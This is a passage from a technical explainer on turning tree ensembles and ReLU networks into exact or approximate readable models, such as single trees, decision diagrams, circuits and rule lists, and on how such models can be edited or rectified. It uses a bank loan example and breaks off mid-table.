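The committee of three has only eight boxes, but ten features with ten thresholds each give $11^{10}$, or about 26 billion.

A program can build an exact tree without listing the boxes. It replaces every leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second, every leaf of the result with a copy of the third, and so on. The final depth is at most the sum of the original depths. Ten trees, each three tests deep, give a tree up to 30 tests deep with up to $8^{10}$ (about 1.1 billion) leaves. But neighbouring boxes often have the same output, so a much smaller tree may be enough.

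### Finding the smallest equivalent tree

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, by Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, describes an algorithm that finds the smallest exact tree. It works on regions, which are rectangular blocks of neighbouring boxes. If every box in a region $R$ has the same output, one leaf is enough and the required depth $\Phi(R)$ is 0. Otherwise, the tree has to cut the region in two at some threshold $c$, and the best cut is the one whose deeper half is as shallow as possible:

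$$\Phi(R) = \min_c \big(1 + \max\{\Phi(R_{\text{left}}), \Phi(R_{\text{right}})\}\big)$$

For the committee, a first cut at an income of £30,000 creates two regions. Applicants with enough income need either low debt or a steady job, and applicants with too little income need both. Each region takes two more tests in the worst case, so the tree has a depth of 3. Starting with either of the other two cuts gives the same depth.

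The algorithm stores the answer for each region so that it never solves the same one twice. There can be even more regions than boxes, about $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ for ten features with ten thresholds each, so it also needs ways to skip most of them. One way uses the fact that a region never needs a deeper tree than a larger region that contains it. Moving a cut to the right enlarges the left part and shrinks the right part. If the left part already needs at least as deep a tree as the right part, moving the cut further right can't make the whole tree shallower. The algorithm can therefore halve the range of possible cuts at each step instead of trying them all.

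This halving works only when the aim is to minimize depth. Minimizing the number of leaves takes longer but gives a tree with less to read. Vidal and colleagues tested both on forests of 10 trees, each at most three tests deep, after sorting continuous features into ten levels. The table shows averages over ten forests per dataset, with the number of leaves as the quantity to minimize:

| Dataset | Features | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the smallest tree | Leaves after pruning | Time to find the smallest tree |
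|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 61 | 890 | 23 | 1,381 s |
| COMPAS | 12 | 47 | 37 | 11 | 0.1 s |
| FICO (credit) | 17 | 47 | 39 | 12 | 0.2 s |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 8 | 43 | 12 | 6 | 0.01 s |
| Diabetes | 8 | 54 | 170 | 31 | 18 s |
| Seeds | 7 | 56 | 215 | 14 | 6 s |

A person can read a tree with 12 leaves, and probably one with 37, and can edit any leaf knowing what effect the edit will have. Exact conversion can therefore work very well for a small forest. On the breast cancer data, however, the smallest exact tree has almost 15 times as many leaves as the whole forest. In tests on parts of the FICO data, the running time grew exponentially with the number of features but much more slowly with the number of trees. The running time fell when the forest had more training data, because the trees' thresholds were then more similar.

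### Why finding or checking the tree is hard

Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard by converting formulas from 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into forests. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. For a formula with $k$ clauses, the forest has one small tree per clause, which votes "true" if that clause holds, and $k-1$ trees that always vote "false". "True" therefore wins only if all $k$ clauses hold.

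If nothing satisfies the formula, the smallest equivalent tree is a single leaf labeled "false". A fast algorithm for finding the smallest tree would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. The same forest shows that even checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble is NP-hard.

### What pruning gives up

Many leaves of an exact tree cover boxes that contain no training data. Some of these boxes describe impossible people, such as pregnant men, and others describe people who are possible but rare. Vidal and colleagues prune the finished tree from the bottom up, removing every test that has no training examples on one side. This reduces the breast cancer tree from 890 leaves to 23.

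The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every training example, but it is now a surrogate. Vidal and colleagues measured its accuracy on new data, not its fidelity to the forest. For the trees of minimum depth, pruning lowered average accuracy only from 80.4% to 80.3%. On the breast cancer data, however, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.6%, so at least 0.7% of the outputs must have changed. On the Seeds data, accuracy stayed at 79.0%, but F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, changed slightly, so some outputs must have changed there too. A new kind of customer could also fall into the boxes that pruning ignored.

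### A faster version and a rerun in 2026

Vidal and colleagues also offer a faster method that produces exact trees, though not necessarily the smallest ones. For each region, it samples 1,000 boxes and chooses the cut that best separates their outputs. If all 1,000 have the same output, an integer programming solver (a general tool for problems with whole-number variables) either proves that the whole region does too or finds an exception. If there is an exception, the method keeps cutting. On the six datasets, the method took 0.28 seconds on average. Its trees were about 23% deeper than the shallowest possible and had about 20% more leaves than the minimum.

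In *A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees*, Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues reran this faster method in 2026 on their own 13 datasets. They again used forests of 10 trees with limited depth, and allowed four hours per conversion. Only two conversions finished. The tree for a dataset on contraceptive choice had 281,752 nodes and took 174 seconds, and the tree for COMPAS had 7,806,968 nodes and took 2,248 seconds. No conversion finished with more or deeper trees.

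COMPAS had needed only 37 leaves in the original study, and the faster method's extra 20% can't account for such a gap. The forests in the rerun probably had many more distinct thresholds, since the original study had reduced each continuous feature to ten levels. But size can't explain every timeout. Three came from versions of a dataset with four features that take five values each. That gives at most 625 boxes, which a program can list almost instantly, so the software or its settings may have caused those timeouts.

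### A majority vote of 21 trees

Even a simple forest can require an enormous tree to replace it. Suppose a bank checks 21 separate yes/no conditions, each with its own one-question tree, and approves a loan if at least 11 answers are "yes". A single tree has to keep checking conditions until 11 answers agree, because until then the remaining answers could still produce either result.

To count the leaves that approve, consider a path that ends with the eleventh "yes" after $j$ answers of "no". Those $j$ answers can come anywhere among the first $10+j$, so there are $\binom{10+j}{j}$ such paths. Adding them up for $j = 0$ to $10$ gives $\binom{21}{10} = 352{,}716$. There are equally many leaves that refuse, for a total of

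$$2\binom{21}{10} = \binom{22}{11} = 705{,}432$$

The total is the same for every order of questions, so reordering them cannot make the tree smaller. With three conditions, the committee's tree has six leaves. The approving paths are yes-yes, yes-no-yes and no-yes-yes, and the refusing paths are their opposites.

Most of this tree is repetition. After ten answers, five of them "yes", which five doesn't matter, but the tree has a separate copy of everything that follows for each of the 252 possible orders. A decision diagram avoids this by letting paths rejoin, so it needs only one node for each combination of "yes" and "no" counts from 0 to 10, or $11 \times 11 = 121$ decision nodes, plus an end point for each outcome.

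The committee's diagram has four decision nodes. The first tests income. Two nodes test debt, one for applicants who passed the income test and one for those who failed it. Applicants with one pass and one failure all reach the same fourth node, which tests the job.

| Trees in the vote | Leaves in the single tree | Decision nodes in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 21 | 705,432 | 121 |
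| 101 | about $4 \times 10^{29}$ | 2,601 |

de Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes*, use the majority vote to prove that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. A forest of $n$ one-question trees has only $3n$ nodes, but the size of any equivalent single tree grows exponentially with $n$. The result also covers boosted trees, since a forest is a boosted ensemble with equal weights. It is stronger than the NP-hardness result, which concerns the time needed to find a tree. A faster algorithm or computer would not help here, because the small tree doesn't exist.

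### Editing a tree and a diagram

Suppose the bank now wants to refuse everyone who fails the last of the 21 conditions, and the tree tests the conditions in order. Applicants reach 184,756 of the approving leaves only after passing the last condition. The other 167,960 approve without testing it, so each needs a new test. In the diagram, only ten arrows lead to approval without testing the last condition. The officer can redirect all ten to one new node that tests it, which brings the diagram to 122 nodes.

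Shared nodes make other edits riskier. The node for five "yes" and five "no" answers lies on 252 paths, and any change below it affects all of them. To change the outcome for just one of them, the officer has to make separate copies of the nodes that follow. Each leaf of a tree lies on only one path, so editing it doesn't affect any others.

A person who lays out the 121 nodes as a grid may notice that the diagram just counts answers, and can then write the policy as "at least 11 of 21". Few real forests are so regular. The 3-SAT forest also shows that diagrams can't always be small and quick to build. If no path in a diagram contains contradictory tests, a program can tell whether any input gets the output "true" by checking whether a path leads to that output. A fast way to turn every forest into such a diagram would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists think is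 impossible.

### Circuits that count votes

A circuit combines conditions with "and" and "or" gates, and one gate's output can feed into several others. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, convert each tree into a small circuit for its vote and then combine the votes with a sorting network, which is made of comparators that each put two values in order. For two yes/no votes $a$ and $b$, the larger is "$a$ or $b$" and the smaller is "$a$ and $b$", so each comparator takes two gates. Once the votes are sorted with the "yes" votes first, the middle one gives the majority.

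For three votes $a$, $b$ and $c$, the middle output is

$$(a \lor b) \land \big(c \lor (a \land b)\big)$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and". For the bank, this means that an applicant needs enough income or low debt, and also needs either a steady job or both of the other two.

With more than two classes, a class can have the most votes without having a majority, so the method compares classes in pairs. Class A has at least as many votes as class B if the number of trees that vote for A plus the number that don't vote for B is at least the total number of trees. The method sorts these two sets of votes together and checks one position in the result. It then joins the results for all rival classes with "and".

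The size of these circuits grows only slightly faster than the number of trees. Across 19 datasets, with forests of 15 to 100 trees, Ji and Darwiche built the circuits for all classes in at most 7.11 seconds. With 1,000 trees, the largest set of circuits had about 3.8 million nodes and took 324 seconds to build.

A small circuit can still be hard to analyse. The 3-SAT forest has a small circuit too, but finding an input that makes its output "true" is as hard as before. Ji and Darwiche therefore have a second method, which represents the votes as decision diagrams and combines those instead. It removes any branch that contradicts an earlier test on the same path. The resulting diagrams, joined by "and" if there are several, are easier to analyse but sometimes much larger. The table shows averages per class:

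| Dataset | Trees | Nodes in the forest | Nodes in the plain circuit | Nodes in the easily analysed form | Time for the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mofn-3-7-10 | 100 | 2,904 | 2,062 | 22 | 0.5 s |
| Banknotes | 100 | 1,996 | 3,080 | 1,783 | 14 s |
| Thyroid | 100 | 2,092 | 9,407 | 293,176 | 2,228 s |
| Wine | 25 | 403 | 1,576 | 2,560,011 | 3,155 s |

The first dataset is artificial and has only ten yes/no features. Its forest of 100 trees shrinks to 22 nodes, which a person could read. The wine forest is much smaller but grows to more than 2.5 million nodes, so a forest's size is a poor predictor of the size of its exact equivalent.

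### Questions the circuits answer quickly

Ji and Darwiche's main aim is to explain individual decisions, not to make the whole model readable. For each decision, a program derives a formula from the diagrams that contains only characteristics of the input at hand. This takes time proportional to the size of the diagrams. From the formula, the program can then work out:

- sufficient reasons, which are minimal sets of the input's characteristics that guarantee the decision whatever the other features are (also known as minimal abductive explanations);
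- necessary reasons, which are minimal sets of features that can reverse the decision if they change in the right way;
- contrastive explanations, which show what would have to change for the model to choose a particular other class;
- robustness, which is the smallest number of features that have to change to reverse the decision, along with every way of reversing it with that few changes.

For an applicant who meets all three of the committee's conditions, any two of them are a sufficient reason for approval. The formula for this decision is "income or debt, and income or job, and debt or job", where each word means that the condition is met. An "or" is false only if both sides fail, so the program adds the number of changes needed to make each side fail and gets 2. The whole formula is false if any one part is false, so the program takes the smallest of the parts' counts, which is also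 2. The bank would therefore refuse the applicant only if at least two conditions changed. Adding the counts is correct only because the two sides of each "or" share no features, which the easily analysed form ensures.

On every dataset in Ji and Darwiche's tests, changing fewer than two features on average was enough to reverse a decision. Listing all the sufficient reasons for a decision took well under a second on most datasets, but about 77 seconds on one with 34 features. An average decision on that dataset had 761 sufficient reasons, all correct but too many to read in practice.

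Adding a rule to a circuit is easy. To refuse everyone with more than £10,000 of debt, the officer can join the old output and "debt is at most £10,000" with one "and" gate. The edit is exact and requires no understanding of the rest of the circuit, but the bank could also put the same check in front of the original forest. The advantage of the easily analysed form is that a program can add the rule with the same operation that combines the votes, and then use the result to explain the new decisions. Changing a gate deep inside the circuit is harder, because its result may affect a large share of all decisions.

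### Neural networks as exact trees

A similar argument applies to ReLU networks, in which each unit either passes on its weighted sum or outputs zero. For any given set of active units, the network reduces to a linear formula. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) introduces RENTT, a method that uses this property to convert the network into a tree. Each level of the tree tests whether one unit is active, and each leaf holds the linear formula for that combination of active units. A network with five hidden units gives a tree with up to $2^5 = 32$ leaves.

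For a recurrent network, the tree needs a level for every unit at every time step. Take a network with a single hidden unit that starts at 0 and follows

$$h(t) = \max\big(0,\; h(t-1) + x(t) - 1\big)$$

The tree for two steps first tests whether $x(1) > 1$. If so, $h(1)$ is $x(1) - 1$, and the next test is whether $x(1) + x(2) > 2$. If not, $h(1)$ is 0, and the next test is whether $x(2) > 1$. This gives four leaves:

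| $x(1) > 1$? | Second test | Final hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| yes | $x(1) + x(2) > 2$: yes | $x(1) + x(2) - 2$ |
| yes | $x(1) + x(2) > 2$: no | 0 |
| no | $x(2) > 1$: yes | $x(2) - 1$ |
| no | $x(2) > 1$: no | 0 |

The tree for 20 steps has $2^{20}$ leaves, or about a million, and can't process a sequence of 21 steps. The network applies the same short formula at each step, but the tree has a separate path for every possible course of the calculation. To change the 1 in the formula to a 2, an analyst would have to change tests and leaves throughout the tree.

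The number of possible leaves doubles with each added unit, so RENTT builds only the branches that the training data use. It can add a branch later if a new input needs one. On the branches it has built, the tree gives the same output as the network up to rounding error. Building the tree this way takes time that grows roughly with the number of hidden units to the power of 1.3 to 1.5. From tests on smaller networks, Monke and colleagues estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes and use 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. These tests used ordinary feedforward networks, which process an input in one pass. For recurrent networks, Monke and colleagues give the derivation and explain how to adapt the algorithm.

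The conversion is exact only if the hidden units use piecewise linear functions, such as ReLU. LSTM and GRU networks normally use curved functions, and approximating those with many short linear pieces would make the tree grow even faster.

Even a small tree of this kind is hard to read, because each test can combine all the inputs. In a loan model, one test might be whether 0.4 times income minus 1.3 times debt plus 0.2 times years in the job exceeds 0.7. In *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability*, Di Teodoro, Monaci and Palagi (2024) also use tests on several features, in a small approximate tree, and acknowledge that such tests are more flexible but less interpretable. An analyst could change the formula in one leaf without changing the others, but would struggle to tell which applicants the change would affect.

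Monke and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may be too complex to understand, so they use the formulas in the leaves to calculate feature importance. These scores come directly from the network's calculations, whereas common methods estimate importance by varying the inputs. But the scores don't give an analyst a rule to edit.

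## Approximating an ensemble with a short rule list or a small tree

A boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each six tests deep, can contain $500 \times 2^6 = 32{,}000$ rules. In *XtracTree*, Charlier and Makarenkov (2021) describe a program that their Canadian bank uses to write every path of a random forest as an "if-then" statement. The printed rules give the same predictions as the forest, and they helped cut the working days needed to put a model into production by up to half. But to work out a decision by hand, a reader still has to find the matching rule in every tree and combine the results.

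A single tree that exactly reproduces an ensemble can be even longer than the ensemble, so a version short enough to read usually has to be a surrogate. Researchers build one by training a small model on the ensemble's predictions, selecting some of the ensemble's own rules, or looking for one tree that resembles all the others.

### Training on the ensemble's predictions

An analyst can run the ensemble on many inputs, replace the true labels with its outputs, and train a small tree or a linear model on the result. Only the outputs matter, so this works for any ensemble, including one that mixes a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network. The standard algorithm for growing the tree is CART:

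1. For every feature and threshold, split the inputs into two groups and calculate how mixed the ensemble's labels are in each. A common measure is the Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, where $p_c$ is the share of inputs with label $c$.
2. Keep the split that lowers the impurity most, averaged over the two groups in proportion to their size.
3. Repeat within each group until its labels all agree or the group is too small to split.
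4. Give each leaf the ensemble's most common output among the inputs that reach it.

Suppose the eight combinations of income, debt and employment are equally common. The committee of three approves half of them, so the impurity is 0.5. Splitting on income creates two groups, each with three-quarters of its labels the same, and lowers the impurity to 0.375. Splitting on debt or employment lowers it by the same amount, so in a real sample chance determines which test comes first. With enough data, the algorithm still produces a six-leaf tree that matches the committee exactly. If the ensemble has 500 deep trees, the algorithm has to stop long before its tree matches the ensemble exactly.

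A tree with one fixed output per leaf needs many leaves to imitate a prediction that rises steadily with income. A variant called SLIM puts a linear formula in each leaf instead. It chooses the split that minimizes the total squared error of the linear formulas fitted on each side. The tree has fewer splits, but the reader also has to understand the formulas.

### Selecting the ensemble's own rules

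Deng (2014), in *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees*, builds an ordered list from rules that the ensemble already contains:

1. Turn every path into a rule, and give it the most common true label among all the training records that meet its conditions.
2. Remove conditions that hardly matter. If a rule's error is $E_0$, and $E_{-i}$ without its $i$-th condition, drop that condition when $(E_{-i} - E_0)/E_0$ is below a threshold such as 0.05.
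3. Discard rules that cover very few records, for example under 1%.
4. Add the rule with the lowest error to the list. Break ties in favour of rules that cover more records, then of shorter ones.
5. Set aside the records that this rule covers, recalculate all the errors on the rest, and return to step 4. Stop when no rule beats a default that always gives the most common remaining label.

In Deng's example, step 2 drops one condition because removing it raises the rule's error only from 10% to 10.4%, a relative increase of 4%. It keeps another because removing that one would double the error.

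The labels and errors come from the true outcomes, so the procedure doesn't guarantee that the list agrees with the ensemble. *Forest-ORE* (2024) found that inTrees lists matched the forest on 90.8% of inputs on average, while a new method that optimizes the whole set of rules matched it on 93.2%. On inputs the forest got wrong, both matched it only about 74% of the time. The rules are therefore a less reliable guide to the forest for someone trying to correct its mistakes.

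Other methods give each rule a weight and add up the results. RuleFit turns every rule $j$ into a column of numbers $r_j$ and solves

$$\min_\beta \Big\| y - \sum_j \beta_j r_j \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

where $y$ holds the outcomes. The second term, known as the lasso penalty, sets most weights to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer rules. Node harvest allows only positive weights and averages the rules that apply to an input. SIRUS ranks rules by how often they recur across the trees. *SIRUS* (2019) introduced it for classification, and Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction*, adapted it to predict numbers.

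A rule set can also leave some inputs uncovered. In *An Interpretable Rule Creation Method for Black-Box Models based on Surrogate Trees*, Parrón Verdasco and García-Cuesta (2024) keep only rules that reach a minimum precision. Across six datasets, their rule sets averaged about 11 rules and covered 89% of the records. They deliberately give no default for the rest, so a bank using such a set would have to send those cases to the original model or to a person.

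### Choosing rules within a budget

RuleFit either keeps a rule at its full length or drops it. If the trees are seven tests deep, the selected rules are long. The 2025 method of Liu and colleagues can also cut a rule short, because it chooses among all the nodes of the ensemble and not just the leaves. Each node $i$ has a yes/no variable $z_i$, which records whether a rule ends there, and a weight $w_i$. The method solves

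$$\min_{z,\,w}\ \frac{1}{2}\Big\| y - \sum_i M_i w_i \Big\|^2 + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\sum_i w_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_i z_i \le K$$

For each training record, $M_i$ holds the average outcome at node $i$ if the record reaches that node and 0 otherwise. The second term discourages large weights. A node that is not selected has weight 0. If a rule ends at a node, no other rule may end below it in the same tree.

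The user sets the budget $K$ and decides how much of it each rule uses, $a_i$. If every $a_i$ is 1, a budget of 12 allows 12 rules of any length. If $a_i$ is the number of tests in the rule, the same budget allows four rules of three tests each, or 12 rules with a single test. The user can also count the number of different features in each rule toward the budget, which leads to models with fewer features overall.

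For any selection of nodes, a standard formula gives the best weights, so only the choice of nodes remains. The resulting objective is convex, so its tangent at one selection never overestimates its value at another. The exact algorithm evaluates one selection, adds the tangent as a lower bound, moves to the selection with the lowest bound, and repeats. When the lowest bound equals the value of a selection it has already found, that selection is optimal.

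Choosing 20 rules from 100 trees of depth 3 took 1.7 seconds with 1,000 records, while two commercial solvers had not finished after three hours. It took almost an hour with 500 trees of depth 4 and 10,000 records. A faster approximate algorithm replaces the budget with a penalty $\lambda \sum_i a_i z_i$ and improves one tree at a time, holding the others fixed. It computed models of many sizes from 500 trees of depth 7 in about five minutes.

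Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error. Let $f^*$ be the true relationship, $\hat f$ the extracted model, $n$ the number of records, $p$ the number of features, $D$ the maximum depth and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. With probability at least $1-\delta_0$,

$$\|\hat f - f^*\|_n^2 \lesssim \inf_{f} \Big\{ \|f - f^*\|_n^2 + \frac{\|w(f)\|^2}{n\gamma} \Big\} + \sigma^2 r + \sigma^2\,\frac{\log(1/\delta_0)}{n}$$

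The left side is the average squared error over the training inputs, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The infimum runs over every weighted selection of the ensemble's rules that fits the budget, so the bound compares the method with the best such selection. The term $r$ is $KD\log(enp)/n$ if the budget limits the number of rules and $K\log(enp)/n$ if it limits the number of tests or features. The extra terms shrink roughly in proportion to $1/n$, but the bound is of little use if no small selection of the ensemble's rules predicts well.

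The guarantee applies to the exact algorithm, or to a run that stops very close to the optimum. The tests on 25 datasets used the approximate algorithm, which has no guarantee. With 10 to 25 rules, its models had a higher $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) on new data than those from any of the four earlier methods tested. The closest competitor was FIRE (Liu and Mazumder, 2023). The new method's $R^2$ was about 8% higher than FIRE's for ensembles of depth 3 and about 50% higher for depth 7, where FIRE could select only long rules. The extracted models' $R^2$ was typically about 10% below the full ensemble's.

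Liu and colleagues also predicted how long patients stay in intensive care, using 217 features from 21,023 admissions. A single tree reached an $R^2$ of 0.21, compared with 0.32 for an ensemble of 1,000 trees and 0.31 for ten rules taken from that ensemble.

These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity, because $y$ holds the true outcomes. Ten rules and 1,000 trees can explain similar shares of the variation and still disagree about individual patients. Replacing $y$ with the ensemble's predictions would fit the rules to the ensemble, but the published results don't show how well that works.

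### One tree to represent the forest

A forest also contains complete trees that someone could simply read. The most representative tree is the one with the smallest average distance to the others:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T_i} \frac{1}{M-1} \sum_{j \neq i} d(T_i, T_j)$$

The distance $d$ can compare, for example, which variables two trees test and how near the top they test them. The method picks one of the forest's own trees, which can be as deep as any other and may test irrelevant variables. In the committee of three, each tree tests a different condition, so all the distances are equal, and whichever tree the method picks ignores two of the three conditions.

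An artificial representative tree can avoid this. To build one, a program starts from an empty tree, tries every candidate split, measures the distance between each resulting tree and the whole forest, and keeps the split that gives the smallest distance. It repeats this until another split would increase the distance, or would leave it unchanged without improving the predictions enough.

### Twelve methods compared

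Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 methods of these kinds on forests of 500 trees. They used 11 simulations, in which they knew which variables mattered, and repeated each one 100 times. They also used 67 public datasets, 28 with numbers to predict and 39 with classes. Where the software allowed, they limited each method to roughly the size of a tree whose leaves each hold at least a tenth of the data, which means about nine tests. The best methods on the public datasets were:

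| Aim | Predicting numbers | Predicting classes |
|---|---|---|
| Match the forest's predictions | SLIM | inTrees |
| Use the same variables as the forest | most representative tree | most representative tree |
| Keep the model small | artificial representative tree | artificial representative tree |
| Predict the true outcomes | SLIM | inTrees |

SLIM came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 datasets with numbers. A plain linear model was among the best three on 14 of them. Where it does almost as well as SLIM, its single formula is easier to read. These are only rankings of 12 surrogates, so even the best one may match the forest poorly.

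Sizes varied widely despite the limit. In the simulations, artificial representative trees contained two to five tests, and inTrees lists usually contained fewer than ten. Node harvest used up to 103 tests, and the most representative tree used up to 671. Nobody can control the size of that tree without changing the forest. SLIM is larger than its count suggests because the count excludes the formulas in its leaves.

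*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) found that RuleFit had the highest fidelity overall. The limit of about nine tests may explain why it did less well here. Mairhöfer and colleagues also tested RuleFit, SIRUS and node harvest as surrogates, each of which grew new trees from the forest's predictions. The results therefore provide little evidence about selecting rules from the original trees. Node harvest failed on 15 of the 28 datasets.

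Some surrogates matched the forest's predictions while using different variables. In one simulation, the label depended on whether exactly one of two variables equalled 1, and 18 other variables were noise. RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best but used a different set of variables. The most representative tree tested most of the noise variables, as the forest did. An analyst studying the data would prefer a surrogate that leaves out the noise variables, but someone who plans to change the forest needs to know that it responds to them.

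In several simulations with linear effects, the linear model's predictions were among the closest to the forest's, but its structural similarity to the forest was low. In a noisy digit-recognition task, the best match was a tree trained on the true labels, without any information from the forest. Two models that learn the same pattern from the same data often make similar predictions.

*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) checks how well extracted rules reflect an ensemble's structure by calculating the share of trees that contain at least one of the rules, or at least one of their conditions. By this measure, a surrogate that tests only income represents one of the committee's three trees.

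### Editing rules that overlap

Unlike the leaves of a single tree, rules taken from many trees can overlap, and an edit to one can then change the effect of others. The following list gives the committee's decision for every applicant, provided that the first matching rule decides and anyone who matches none is refused:

1. If debt is above £10,000 and the job has lasted less than two years, refuse.
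2. If income is at least £30,000, approve.
3. If debt is at most £10,000 and the job has lasted at least two years, approve.

Read alone, rule 2 approves everyone with enough income. In fact, applicants with too much debt and no steady job never reach it. Suppose the officer wants to refuse everyone with debt above £10,000. The effect of an edit depends on its place in the list:

| Edit | Applicants whose decision changes |
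|---|---|
| Shorten rule 1 to "if debt is above £10,000, refuse" | enough income, too much debt, steady job: now refused |
| Add the same rule at the end | none |
| Delete rule 1 to make room for a new one | enough income, too much debt, no steady job: now approved |

Only the first edit does what the officer wants. The rule at the end never reaches the applicants it was meant to catch, because rule 2 has already approved them. This is easy to see with three rules, but in a list of 30, the officer would have to compare an edited rule with every rule after it. inTrees selected those later rules by their errors on only the cases that earlier rules left over.

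A weighted set has no order, but its rules share every decision. The committee's policy is also

$$\text{score} = -1.5 + [\text{enough income}] + [\text{low debt}] + [\text{steady job}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the bank approves scores above 0. Deleting the income rule takes a point from everyone with enough income. Those who also meet exactly one other condition are now refused, although nobody wrote a rule against them. To enforce the debt policy, the officer has to make two changes together: double the weight of low debt and lower the constant to −2.5.

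The ten rules for intensive care show the same problem in a real model. Four of them use the number of different diagnoses. A ventilated patient with 22 diagnoses can meet the conditions of three of these rules and of another rule about ventilation. The rules that apply to this patient then add 2.93, 3.05, 1.86 and 2.35 days, or 10.19 days in total. A doctor who thinks the number of diagnoses counts for too much could delete the rule that uses nothing else, but that would remove only 1.86 days from the total.

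Every rule in SIRUS has an "else" value, so deleting a rule changes every prediction. In a model of ozone levels in Los Angeles, one rule gives 7 if the temperature is below 65°F and 19 otherwise, with a weight of 0.12. Deleting this rule lowers the forecast by 0.84 on cool days and by 2.28 on warm ones. An analyst can refit the remaining weights, but similar rules may then take over part of the deleted rule's effect. Two other rules test the same temperature measurement at different thresholds, and Bénard and colleagues note that such closely related rules dilute each other's weights.

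### Whether the same rules come back

If a bank retrains its model every few months and gets a different rule list each time, an edit to last quarter's list may have no counterpart in the new one. Bénard and colleagues measure stability by the share of rules that two lists $A$ and $B$ have in common:

$$S = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Two lists of ten rules that share six rules have a stability of 0.6. By definition the lists should come from independent samples, but Bénard and colleagues split one dataset into ten parts and train on nine of them, leaving out a different part each time. Any two of these training sets share eight ninths of their records, so the test is easier than comparing lists from two separate samples.

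RuleFit and node harvest typically return 30 to 50 rules. The list differs each time they run, even on the same data, because the trees are partly random. In addition, many of RuleFit's candidate rules are nearly identical. The lasso tends to keep one of them and drop the rest, and a small change in the data can alter which one it keeps.

SIRUS changes several steps of rule extraction to make the selected rules more stable. It allows splits only at a few fixed positions, usually the deciles of each feature, so that two trees can't produce "income below £30,000" and "income below £30,050" as different rules. It then grows thousands of trees and keeps the rules whose frequency exceeds a threshold, chosen to balance accuracy against a target stability of 90%. After removing redundant rules, it spreads the weights over similar rules instead of picking one.

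Bénard and colleagues found SIRUS's rule lists much more stable than those of RuleFit and node harvest, with comparable accuracy. However, SIRUS selects mostly rules with one or two tests, since longer ones rarely recur, and may miss an exception that applies to a small group of customers. Mairhöfer and colleagues did not measure stability, so their comparison of 12 methods doesn't show which would give an editor the same rules after retraining.

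## Correcting a tree one logical rule at a time

Deleting one rule from an overlapping set can change decisions that the editor did not mean to change. Rectification avoids this. The user states a classification rule, such as "if debt is above £10,000, refuse", and a program changes the classifier to obey it without changing the output on any other input.

Coste-Marquis and Marquis (2023), in *Rectifying Binary Classifiers*, start from six postulates, which are conditions that any such correction should meet:

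1. The result is still a classifier, with one definite output for every input.
2. An output stays as it was if it already complies with the user's rules, or if the rules do not settle it.
3. Wherever the rules settle the output, the new classifier gives that output.
4. Rules that contradict each other on every input change nothing.
5. Rewording the rules or the classifier without changing their meaning makes no difference.
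6. The result depends only on the features and the output, not on any auxiliary variables in the formulas.

For a yes/no classifier, only one operation satisfies all six postulates. For any input, the rules require "yes", require "no", require neither, or contradict each other. Postulate 3 determines the output in the first two cases, and postulate 2 determines it in the other two. With several labels, more than one operation can satisfy the postulates. Suppose one label is whether to grant a loan and another is whether to ask for a guarantor. If a rule changes the first label, the postulates allow the second to change or stay the same.

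Let $C$ be the set of inputs that the old classifier accepts, $A$ the inputs that the rules require it to accept, and $N$ the inputs that they require it to refuse. Inputs on which the rules conflict belong to neither $A$ nor $N$. The new accepted set is

$$C' = (C \setminus N) \cup A$$

For a single rule that covers the inputs in $\varphi$, this becomes $C \cup \varphi$ if the rule accepts and $C \setminus \varphi$ if it refuses.

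### Applying a rule to a tree or a forest

To add a rule for refusing applicants, a program finds every path in the tree that ends in "approve" and that an applicant covered by the rule could follow. It replaces the leaf at the end of each path with tests for the rule's conditions that the path has not already settled, which lead to "refuse" if all of them hold. It then removes any test whose answer follows from earlier ones or whose two branches are identical.

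A program can rectify a random forest by rectifying each of its trees. In the committee of three, the income and job trees would then approve only applicants who also have at most £10,000 of debt, as the debt tree already does. All three trees would refuse anyone with more debt and vote as before on everyone else. Unlike adding two copies of the debt tree, this correction has no side effects, and it works equally well with 500 trees. A check in front of the unchanged forest would give the same decisions, but the rectified model is still a forest, so programs that explain forests can explain the new rule too.

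Boosted trees add up numbers instead of votes. Coste-Marquis and Marquis first split each tree into several yes/no trees, one for each value in its leaves, and use that value as the new tree's weight. If a rule requires acceptance, the program has to set the trees with negative weights to "no". If it set every tree to "yes", the negative weights could cancel the positive ones.

### The loan example

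Rules can also come from another model. Audemard and colleagues use rectification to bring a small decision tree closer to a boosted ensemble. In their example, a bank knows each customer's salary in thousands of dollars, whether they have repaid an earlier loan, and whether they have a permanent position.

The small tree approves customers who earn more than 30 and have repaid a loan, and customers who earn more than 20 and have a permanent position. The ensemble has two trees and approves if their sum is above 0:

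| Salary | Loan repaid | Permanent position | Sum of the two trees | Ensemble | Small tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 20 | either | either | −1 − 2 = −3 | refuse | refuse |
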